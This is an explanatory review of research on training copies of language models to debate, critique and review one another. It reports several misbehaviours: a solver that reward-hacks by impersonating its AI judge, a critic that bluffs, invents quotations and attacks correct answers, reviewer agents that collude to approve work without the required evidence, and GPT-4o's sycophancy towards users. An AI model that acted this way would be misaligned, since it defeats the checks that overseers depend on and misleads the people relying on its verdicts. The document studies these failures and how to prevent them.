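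Trained copies may have become more likely to follow a wrong peer, which would make debate less useful. They may also have had less to gain from debate, because training had already taught each copy what it would otherwise have learned from its peers. Or random sampling may have done more damage to the trained models' first answers, especially those of the smallest model. Counting how often the trained copies changed from right to wrong, as the researchers did for the untrained ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

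## Training on debates with a reward for being right or for winning

Training on debates can teach copies of a model to correct one another when they are rewarded for correct answers instead of agreement. In the most informative experiment, copies trained this way gave up fewer right answers after reading their peers' responses and fixed more of their wrong ones. Rewarding a model for winning arguments has more mixed effects. In one experiment, it made the model better at solving problems but also taught it to attack right answers whenever it played the critic.

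### Two conflicting solutions and a known answer

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. It needs an outside check, in this case the known answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers each question eight times, separately. A response earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is not. The researchers keep only questions that produced both right and wrong responses.
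2. For half of these questions, software picks two of the eight responses.
3. The model reads the first response as its own earlier answer and the second as another agent's. The prompt asks it to find where they conflict, explain which steps are wrong, and then switch or defend its answer.
4. The model writes four or eight new responses, depending on its size. Each again earns +1 or −1 for its final answer.
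5. Both sets of responses update the same weights.

The push on a response is again its reward minus the average reward in its set, and the training then rescales the pushes. Suppose three of the first eight responses to the fence question give 42 and five give 36. The average reward is −0.25, so the push is +1.25 on each 42 and −0.75 on each 36. A majority reward would have favoured 36. The model then reads one response of each kind and writes eight more, six of which give 42. The average is now 0.5, so each 42 gets a push of +0.5 and each 36 gets −1.5.

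The researchers tried two ways of picking the pair. Random pairing takes any two responses, which in the fence example would be one 42 and one 36 just over half the time, and two 36s a little over a third of the time. After reading two 36s, the model earns the reward only if it writes 42, so these pairs train it to reject a wrong consensus. Frequency-based pairing takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two always disagree. The software shuffles their order because the most common answer is right more often, and the model could otherwise learn to favor the first response.

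With frequency-based pairing, if one of the two answers is right and the order is random, a model that always defends its supposed earlier answer is right half the time, and so is a model that always switches. Both earn an average reward of zero. The model sees only one response for each answer, even if five of the eight samples gave 36, so it has no majority to follow. But this also means it never practises holding out against four peers who all give the same wrong answer.

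### More corrections and fewer new errors

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which used the same reward for separate answers but left out the second turn. Five copies of each trained model then debated for one round. The table shows average percent accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Single answer | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate |
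|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| | Random pairs | 32.0 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| | Random pairs | 50.6 | 53.7 | 55.6 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| | Random pairs | 54.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

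Discussion added almost nothing to a vote after ordinary training, but after training with frequency-based pairs it added 3.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Single answers also improved, but by less. Two of the four tests contain only 30 problems each, so small differences between methods mean little. However, the gain from debate was larger after debate training in all three models.

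The researchers also counted how often copies changed their answers, which the studies of majority labels did only for untrained models. The next table compares the percentages for Qwen3-4B after one round with ordinary training and with frequency-based pairs.

| Test | Right to wrong, ordinary | Right to wrong, debate-trained | Wrong to right, ordinary | Wrong to right, debate-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
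| MATH500 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Average | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Corrections rose on every test and new errors fell on three of the four, which is good evidence of mutual correction. If training had only made the model follow its peers more often or less often, corrections and new errors would have risen or fallen together. However, the copies might have made some of these changes on a second look without any peers. The counts also don't show what happened when most peers were wrong, which matters most for conformity.

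Better individual answers did not always produce a better group answer. On MATH500, the debate-trained copies made more corrections than new errors, yet the accuracy of their vote fell from 87.0% to 85.9% after the debate. A correction changes the vote only if it changes which answer leads, and many corrections probably happened in groups whose majority was already right. With ordinary training, accuracy fell further, from 86.9% to 83.1%.

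Extra computation does not explain the gains. After debate, Qwen3-4B scored 55.8% when it had 125 steps of debate training and 52.9% when it had 200 steps of ordinary training, which used more computation. The debate-trained model's vote on first answers was a percentage point lower than the other model's, so the improvement came from the discussion.

A better prompt could not replace the training either. When the researchers told copies to reflect before revising their answers, the ordinary model's accuracy fell during debate from 46.6% to 44.0%, while the debate-trained model's rose from 49.9% to 51.4%. Debate training also helped groups that combined different models. A group of three copies of Qwen3-4B and two of the weaker Qwen2.5-3B gained 5.0 points from debate when all five had debate training, and 2.5 points when none had.

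The critiques improved less than the answers. Another language model graded the critiques on a nine-point scale, and the average score rose from 3.2 to 3.7. Much of that rise came from more specific criticism, while the score for correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a copy can earn it by choosing the right solution even if it misdescribes what is wrong with the other one.

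*CoRe* (2026) also rewards correct answers, but it trains several different models together instead of copies of one model. It adds a reward for solutions that differ from one another, and a recovery reward for when a model that had failed solves the problem after a hint from a peer that succeeded. The reward for variety should counteract the models' tendency to become alike as they learn from one another. The recovery reward trains models to accept correct help, but if every hint comes from a successful peer, it cannot train them to reject bad hints.

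### Teaching a copy to persuade its partner

A copy that has the right answer helps the group only if it keeps that answer and can explain it. In *Collaborative Reasoner*, Ni, Desai and colleagues (2025) set up conversations in which two agents have to reject wrong solutions, convince each other of the right one and agree on it. They measure whether the pair agrees on a correct answer, how well an agent can change its partner's mind (persuasiveness) and how well it can hold a position (assertiveness). Before training, models often failed in these conversations even on problems they could solve alone.

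The researchers had a model talk to itself and trained it on the turns that led the other copy to the correct solution. In the fence example, if the first copy lists the seven posts one by one and the second copy then changes its answer from 36 to 42, the first copy's message becomes a good example. A message that persuades the first copy to change from 42 to 36 does not, because 36 is wrong. If the majority answer were used as the label and most answers were 36, the message leading to 36 could have become the good example instead.

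The conference version of *Collaborative Reasoner* reports that the trained models scored up to 16.7 percentage points higher than the same base models fine-tuned to reason alone. An earlier version reported a gain of up to 29.4%, but over a single agent's step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with a fine-tuned model is stricter because it accounts for the gains from training on the tasks without a partner.

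The agents' higher accuracy could have come from better first answers rather than from resisting wrong partners. Human evaluation gives more relevant evidence. People who compared conversations found that the trained agents disagreed more effectively and sounded more natural. This suggests that the agents resisted wrong answers better, but it does not measure how often an agent with the right answer kept it.

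Training a model to persuade also risks making its wrong answers more convincing. The training data contain only persuasion toward correct answers, but if the model learns a generally convincing style, it will also use that style when it is wrong, because it does not detect its own mistakes. Its partner must then improve at judging arguments by at least as much to avoid being misled more often.

### Resisting and accepting have to be trained together

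To learn when to accept a peer's argument, a model needs training examples where it should have kept its answer and examples where it should have switched. If a developer uses only the first kind, the model can succeed by ignoring everyone, and if the developer uses only the second, it can succeed by always giving in. Suppose the model disagrees with a peer on 100 questions, and the model is right on 50 and the peer on the other 50. Either habit produces 50 correct answers, while a model that judges each argument well can get more.

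Persuasion-balanced training, developed in 2024, builds such a mixture from debates. Two models discuss a question, and the researchers branch the conversation at several points to get alternative responses. They compare these responses to create preference pairs that teach the model when to accept persuasion and when to resist it. In the fence debate, the first copy would learn to prefer keeping 42 over switching to 36, and the second would learn to prefer switching to 42 over keeping 36.

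*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests the same idea in conversations where a speaker tries either to mislead a model or to correct it. Preference learning on both kinds of persuasion made the model more resistant to misinformation and more open to corrections. Neither prompting nor training on resistance alone achieved both. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54%.

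A model that had learned to refuse every challenge could also show that increase, so the accompanying gain in openness to corrections is essential evidence that the model learned more than refusal. The result shows that preference learning can improve both abilities, but not how the trained model would behave among several copies of itself, which apply pressure through their numbers as well as their arguments.

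### Paying for critiques that help

The methods so far depend on known answers, at least during training. Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, try to reward useful criticism without them. Four copies of a model, with different roles such as skeptic or careful verifier, go through this procedure:

1. Each copy writes a solution.
2. Each copy compares pairs of solutions, without seeing the others' rankings, and writes critiques.
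3. Each copy revises its solution after reading the critiques of it.
4. Each copy ranks the revised solutions.

The researchers convert the comparisons into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance that solution a beats solution b = e^(V_a)/(e^(V_a) + e^(V_b)),

where V is a solution's score. A solution that scores 0.28 higher than another should therefore win about 57% of comparisons between them. The software finds the scores that best fit the copies' judgements, once before the revisions and once after.

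A critic earns a reward if the solution it criticised gains in score:

critique reward = sum over criticised peers of max(0, final score − initial score).

In one conversation, a copy pointed out a counting error, the other copy fixed it, and the solution's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic earned 0.28. In another, a copy attacked a correct proof with invalid reasoning, and the proof's score fell from 0.82 to 0.80, so the critic earned nothing. Copies earn no reward for their first rankings, because they could otherwise rank every solution low at the start and be rewarded for the later rise.

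The reward still depends partly on agreement, however. Each copy also earns a reward for its solution's final score and for the share of its final comparisons that match the majority's. The system therefore depends on what the copies collectively think is good. If most of them believe a fence has one post per panel, a critique that changes an answer from 42 to 36 can raise the solution's score and earn a reward. Sui and Hooi rely on starting with models whose judgements already tend to be right.

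The critique reward also doesn't penalise a critic for lowering a peer's score, since the reward can't fall below zero. Suppose a peer's score is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1, whatever the critic writes. The critic then earns an average of 0.05 for each peer it criticises, so criticising three peers earns three times as much as criticising one. The researchers expect copies to defend their correct solutions, but a good defence protects a solution only if the other copies recognise it as good.

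Despite these weaknesses, the method did better than majority rewards. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 87.1% with the method and 78.8% when copies went through the same conversation but were rewarded for matching the majority's answer. On AIME 2024, the scores were 76.5% and 69.8%. The researchers trained on problems from the tests, though without the answers, so these scores do not measure performance on new problems.

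Removing the critique reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 87.1% to 83.5%, and lowered the correlation between the copies' final rankings and actual correctness from 0.78 to 0.55. Removing the reward for matching the majority's comparisons lowered accuracy to 85.2% and the correlation to 0.68. Some pressure to agree therefore helped here, although rewarding good criticism helped more. Removing the blind first ranking caused the largest drops, to 82.5% and 0.45.

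On DeepMath, the trained copies corrected 82.4% of the solutions that were initially wrong and changed 3.1% of the initially correct ones to wrong ones. On AIME 2025, these rates were 41.2% and 9.4%. The trained copies accepted many good corrections and resisted most bad ones, but Sui and Hooi don't report the same rates for untrained copies, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the training.

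### Winning before a judge

Competitive debate bases the reward on a judge's decision instead of a known answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training agents in a zero-sum game in which each tries to convince the judge. Each agent then has a reason to expose flaws in its opponent's reasoning, which should help a judge who could not have found them alone. But the agent that persuades the judge gets the reward even if it is wrong.

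In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The training made the judge more accurate, which counts against the objection. But because the debaters had to defend their assigned answers, the experiment did not test whether they would resist a wrong peer or accept a correct one.

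In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which answer to defend. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdict determines the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task well.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays two parts. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, it argues against that solution. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, then judges eight times whether the solver's final answer is right. If it judges the answer right six times, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Their rewards always add up to 1, so they cannot both gain by going easy on each other. Both parts contribute to each update of the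 shared weights.

The researchers compared this with training the solver on the judge's verdict without a critic, and with training it on known answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on known answers.

Keeping accuracy stable after its peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts still matched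 the known answers about as well as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate training was slower because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A fixed critic gave no clear benefit, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the solver.

### Better answers from a dishonest critic

The critic's behavior largely confirmed the objection that a reward for winning favors persuasion over truth. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it not to. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations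 or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

The solver could still learn from such a critic, because its incentive to be right depends on the difference between how often the judge accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose that without a critic the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the solver's average reward by only 0.1. If a critic attacks every solution and these rates fall to 70% and 30%, being right raises the average reward by 0.4. The critic has misled the judge about some right solutions, but it has reduced the average reward for wrong ones much more. If its tricks work so well that the judge accepts 5% of both kinds, being right does not raise the average reward at all.

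In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer ones. This restored the balance, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A limit may also leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

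The reward overrode the solver's instructions, as it did the critic's instruction to be fair. A solver prompted to give wrong answers did so at first, but with training it reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. In this setting, solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

A further test shows why honest criticism was hard to train. The researchers first used known answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could tell good solutions from bad ones, but the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for truthful arguments to win reliably.

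The researchers weakened the judge by disabling its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. This judge was more reliable with debate than without a critic, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With that reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But letting the solver reply did not make the debaters more honest. The critic kept bluffing, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

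Kenton and colleagues report, however, that reward hacking increased when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team suspects the results differed because the starting model had already nearly mastered those problems, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and training methods, so nobody has shown which difference mattered.

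The gain in accuracy and the steadier judge don't show how the trained model would treat its peers in a cooperative debate. The solver wrote its answer before reading the critique, and its only later turn was a rebuttal, so its higher score doesn't show that it could accept a correction. As the critic, the model learned to resist almost everything, including right answers. Because both roles train the same weights, that habit could carry over to cooperative debates, but it could also be limited to prompts that ask for a critique.

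### Training for questions that nobody can check

Most of the strongest results rely on known answers, but developers would most like to use debate on questions without them. For those questions, a weaker judge or the copies' own rankings can supply the reward. Both worked better than the simpler alternatives in these experiments, but the researchers tested them on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judging to be harder for subjective tasks, where a judge cannot use a calculation to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

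Another option is to train debating skills on questions with known answers and use them on other kinds of questions. Liu and colleagues took models trained only on mathematics and tested them on common sense, medical knowledge, plausible continuations of a text and human preferences between responses. On average, debate lowered the accuracy of the ordinary model's vote from 71.9% to 70.7%. Debate raised accuracy from 73.1% to 73.6% for the model given debate training on random pairs, and from 73.6% to 73.8% for the one trained on frequency-based pairs. About half of the debate-trained models' lead after debate was already present in their first answers. The rest arose mostly because debate no longer lowered accuracy, so the debating skill carried over only weakly.

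Training on mathematics problems did not carry over to summarizing news articles in any useful way. Over two rounds of debate, the word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 35.8 to 32.8 for the ordinary model and from 36.0 to 32.9 for the model trained on frequency-based pairs. Word overlap is a crude measure, but these scores are no evidence that learning to choose between two solutions to a mathematics problem had taught the copies to improve one another's writing.

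A developer can tell that training has gone wrong, even without known answers, if the critic starts to win nearly every debate or the solver starts to write as if it were the judge. But detecting that the judge is slowly becoming less accurate takes at least a small sample of independently checked answers, as with majority rewards.

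## Mutual approval and uneven effort among copies

Copies that review each other's work can start approving it without checking when approval increases their reward. In the main experiments on this, the model's weights stayed fixed, and the copies developed the habit from feedback they remembered from earlier rounds. Training two copies together has produced a different failure, in which one copy does nearly all the work.

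### When silence pays both sides

Colluding copies can approve each other's work unchecked, and unlike a conforming copy, they don't have to change their own answers. Whether collusion increases their rewards depends on how those rewards are linked. Competitive debate is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) points out that if a debate is not zero-sum, debaters have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. In one of its examples, both agents earn a reward if both answers seem good.

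Suppose each agent's answer has a hidden flaw. In a zero-sum contest, an agent that exposes the other's flaw might gain a point while the other loses one, so staying silent means giving up a point. If each agent instead gets 1 point when both answers look good and 0 otherwise, exposing a flaw loses both agents a point. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They raise it as a problem for future work, explaining why agents might collude but giving no evidence of how often they do.

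### A record too long to send

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game that provides such evidence, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe the game and use it for training. Two copies of a model play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode runs as follows:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as looking for a bug in a piece of code, and software logs every step it takes with its tools.
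2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct, and they find out which verdicts were wrong.
5. Each agent writes a private note to keep for later episodes.

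The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages can hold only about 1,000, so an agent never receives the complete log and the rules require it to reject the work. But the agents' work is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rules usually learns that its verdict was wrong. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the complete log.

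In the original study, 93.6% of runs across ten models became collusive at some point. Luo and colleagues then ran Qwen3.6-27B on ten sequences of tasks. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth, and both agents accepted in 97.5% of the last four episodes. Over all ten episodes, the collusion rate was 65.0%. On the same tasks, rates in the original study ranged from 14.0% for Gemma 4 31B to 85.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but still colluded in 82.0% of episodes.

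The change usually starts in the agents' private notes. In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% of verdicts after such a note were acceptances, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

The Qwen agents' approvals had stopped carrying any information about which work was sound. The rates that Luo and colleagues report imply that the agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%). This supports calling the behavior "collusion", though the word may seem harsh for agents that stop following a rule they cannot satisfy when their peers are usually right.

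### Why blind approval pays

If an agent has no log and its peer's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns an average of 10p points from this verdict, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more whenever p exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.87, the averages are 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting.

A developer might try to fix this with a penalty for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, and let accepting faulty work cost an additional λ. The average rewards are then

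accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

rejecting: (1 − p) − p.

Rejecting pays more only if λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| How often peers are right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

As agents become more competent, blind acceptance goes wrong less often, so the penalty has to be larger. A penalty that works at the start of training may therefore be too small once the agents have improved. Luo and colleagues add that very large penalties for rare events make the training signal erratic.

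### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by making the training reward depend on whether the log arrived. Software checks whether at least 99% of it appears word for word in the peer's messages. Each verdict then earns the following reward:

| What the reviewer received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |
| Complete log of correct work | +1 | −1 |
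| Complete log of faulty work | −1 | +1 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for any value of p. When the log can be sent, a correct verdict earns more than a blind rejection, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy. The agents trained both with and without the tight message limit, and they still saw the game's original points and feedback.

The method also gives each step its own credit. Suppose an agent plays the same tasks four times. In every run it accepts without the log in the third episode, and in one run it also does so in the second. The runs score −1, −1, −1 and −2, for an average of −1.25. If training gave each whole run a single score relative to this average, it would reinforce every step in the three better runs by +0.25, including the forbidden acceptances.

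PROVE compares each step only with the same step in the other runs. Before rescaling, the acceptance in the second episode gets a push of −0.75 and each of the three rejections gets +0.25. The acceptances in the third episode get no push because there are no rejections to compare them with.

Each message receives the average reward of the two agents' verdicts, and each private note receives the reward of its writer's next verdict. Steps toward an agent's own answer receive +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. This reward matters because the agents use the same weights to do the tasks and to review them. After four training updates, agents trained without it solved 80.8% of their tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, while agents trained with it solved 86.7% and colluded in 8.3%.

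After 192 training runs of six episodes each, collusion on new ten-episode sequences fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. The agents solved 87.0% of tasks both before and after training. When paired with untrained partners, trained agents accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 69.0% for their partners.

The trained agents still faced pressure to accept, since most rejections still brought the message that the verdict was wrong. But they wrote a note loosening the rule after 32% of these messages, compared with 78% before training. After such a note, they accepted without the log 9% of the time, down from 72%. In the one remaining collusive episode, an agent had written that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

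An agent that rejected everything would also bring collusion to zero here, so the version in which the log can be sent is a better test. In that version, agents accepted about 92% of the time once the complete log had arrived, both before and after training, so they had not simply learned to refuse. Training taught them to insist on evidence, but it made them only a little better at finding faults in the work. The reported rates imply that they rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces of work in this version after training, compared with 8 of 26 before.

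### What the agents remember

The untrained agents' weights never changed during the game, so their collusion must have come from what they read and wrote while playing. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested this by altering the agents' memories in a shorter version of the game, using 15 pairs of copies for each of three models. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then resumed play from it under various conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

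| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward starts the collusion, and memory keeps it going after the reward is gone. Copies with the same weights go back to rejecting when their memories are wiped, and they collude again only if they relearn it through the reward. Cahyono chose pairs that had already colluded within ten episodes, so the persistence rates may be higher than for pairs in general.

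The pair openly agreed before colluding in only 9 of the 45 histories. In the rest, an agent had relaxed the rule on its own. Agents with a history of collusion could still review work. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, they accepted 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

### Has training itself produced collusion?

Training a model on such runs could move a habit from the copies' memories into the model's weights. Luo and colleagues argue that rewarding outcomes during training would reinforce blind acceptance, and their calculation supports this, but they did not train a model that way. No published experiment appears to have done so and then tested the copies with empty memories. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets and from models that judge their own answers.

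Firms collude if they keep prices high and respond to undercutting so that it is unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning. They then forced one seller to cut its price and measured the other's response. Copies of Qwen3-0.6B that had trained against each other priced near the competitive level and ignored the cut. When trained against a scripted rival that undercut it, the model learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of the resulting model kept prices high and made undercutting unprofitable.

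Training can therefore put collusion into the weights, but training against copies did not do so in this pricing game. The result may not carry over to reviewers, because the models were very small and reviewers do not gain from approval the way sellers gain from high prices. Similar agents do seem to collude on prices more easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), matched pairs of agents sustained high prices, and differences between agents weakened the effect, although a difference in model size alone did little. Collusion also does not require weight changes. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more stable collusion after optimising only the agents' prompts for profit.

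Training has led a model to approve more of its own wrong answers without collusion. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers, then used preference learning to favour the answers it had approved. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was that low because the required format suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy was about 9 points after training.

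The judge in this experiment received no reward for approving answers. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89% after training compared with 65% before, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

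In the fence example, a reviewer that has already counted seven posts is hard to persuade that the answer is 36. The method depends on the reviewer's ability to solve the problem, and it made a small model worse at judging computer code. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats agreement between roles with the same weights as an unreliable check.

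### One copy stops contributing

Joint training has changed how much work each copy does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an existing method in which one model plays two roles with the same weights. The two roles take turns, with a planner breaking a problem into steps and a solver carrying them out. Both share a reward that depends on the final answer.

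To measure each role's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training. As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The solver often copied or summarised the planner's text, or left its turn blank.

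Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. Averages over seven mathematics tests are more informative. The two roles averaged 50.2% without training and 52.0% with it, while a single agent trained on its own averaged 55.1%, so adding the second role hurt performance.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how training averages over turns, which divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter run is reinforced three times as strongly, other things being equal. Early in training, runs with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter, so this rule favoured them. The same division should penalise short failures more heavily, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. The averaging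 can therefore explain the solver's idleness only to the extent that the short runs succeeded.

Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded each message for its influence on the next one and trained the solver to discard its earlier work and restart when that helped. With all three changes, average accuracy rose to 58.4%, and both roles' influence grew during training. But influence is an imperfect measure of effort, because a confident mistake can also change what the other role writes next.

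### Checks that benefit someone else

In Holmström's 1982 economic model of moral hazard in teams, members do too little because each bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a share of what that effort adds. If a check takes effort valued at c and adds V to the team's result, it is worth doing when V exceeds c. But the member who does it gains only when αV exceeds c, where α is that member's share.

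In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game on this model. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That agent has to pay a fee k and give up a reward of 0.35 for its own work to find out, and it can then post a warning.

In a simplified version with a scripted partner, investigating adds 1 to the team's total. It therefore benefits the team whenever 0.35 + k is less than 1, but it benefits the investigator only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k. If the fee k is 0.10, the investigator needs more than 45%, so an equal split is enough. If k is 0.20, it needs more than 55%, so with an equal split the investigator loses by making a check that benefits the team.

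Some models followed this private incentive closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when doing so would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always did when it would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also changed their behaviour near the predicted point. But Claude Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its payoff, although it understood the payoffs. In its stated reasons, it sometimes put the other agent's safety first. In the full game, however, where both agents chose freely, Fable 5 investigated only 26.7% of the time, and its teams never succeeded.

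Training could teach the whole sequence of investigating, warning and acting on the warning, or just part of it. SmolLM3-3B's team success rose from 0.9% to 64.7% after the model imitated scripted examples. The same training raised Qwen3-0.6B's investigation rate from 0.4% to 74.5%, but useful information reached the other agent only 6.0% of the time and team success was 0.7%.

Rewarding the team's result did not guarantee checking either. Malenfant optimised prompts for the game's reward without changing the model's weights. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of investigation fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts encoded a pattern in the game, that the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, success with these prompts fell to zero, although the same model succeeded every time with its original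 prompt.

Malenfant then tried crediting an investigation only if it improved the result over a replay without it, wherever the unsafe option was. Agents with prompts optimised this way kept investigating when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole sequence almost every time, but the smaller open models still often failed to use the warnings they received.

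## Observations of models in use and of copies talking freely

Outside controlled experiments, the evidence on agreement is mixed. A change in training made OpenAI's ChatGPT too agreeable with its users, and copies of Anthropic's Claude that had no task drifted into praising each other. But agents on the social network Moltbook seemed to influence one another very little. These observations show where agreement arises when no experimenter has set up a majority or a wrong answer, but none of them tests what a model learns from dialogues among its copies.

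### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

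OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its second explanation was more technical. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

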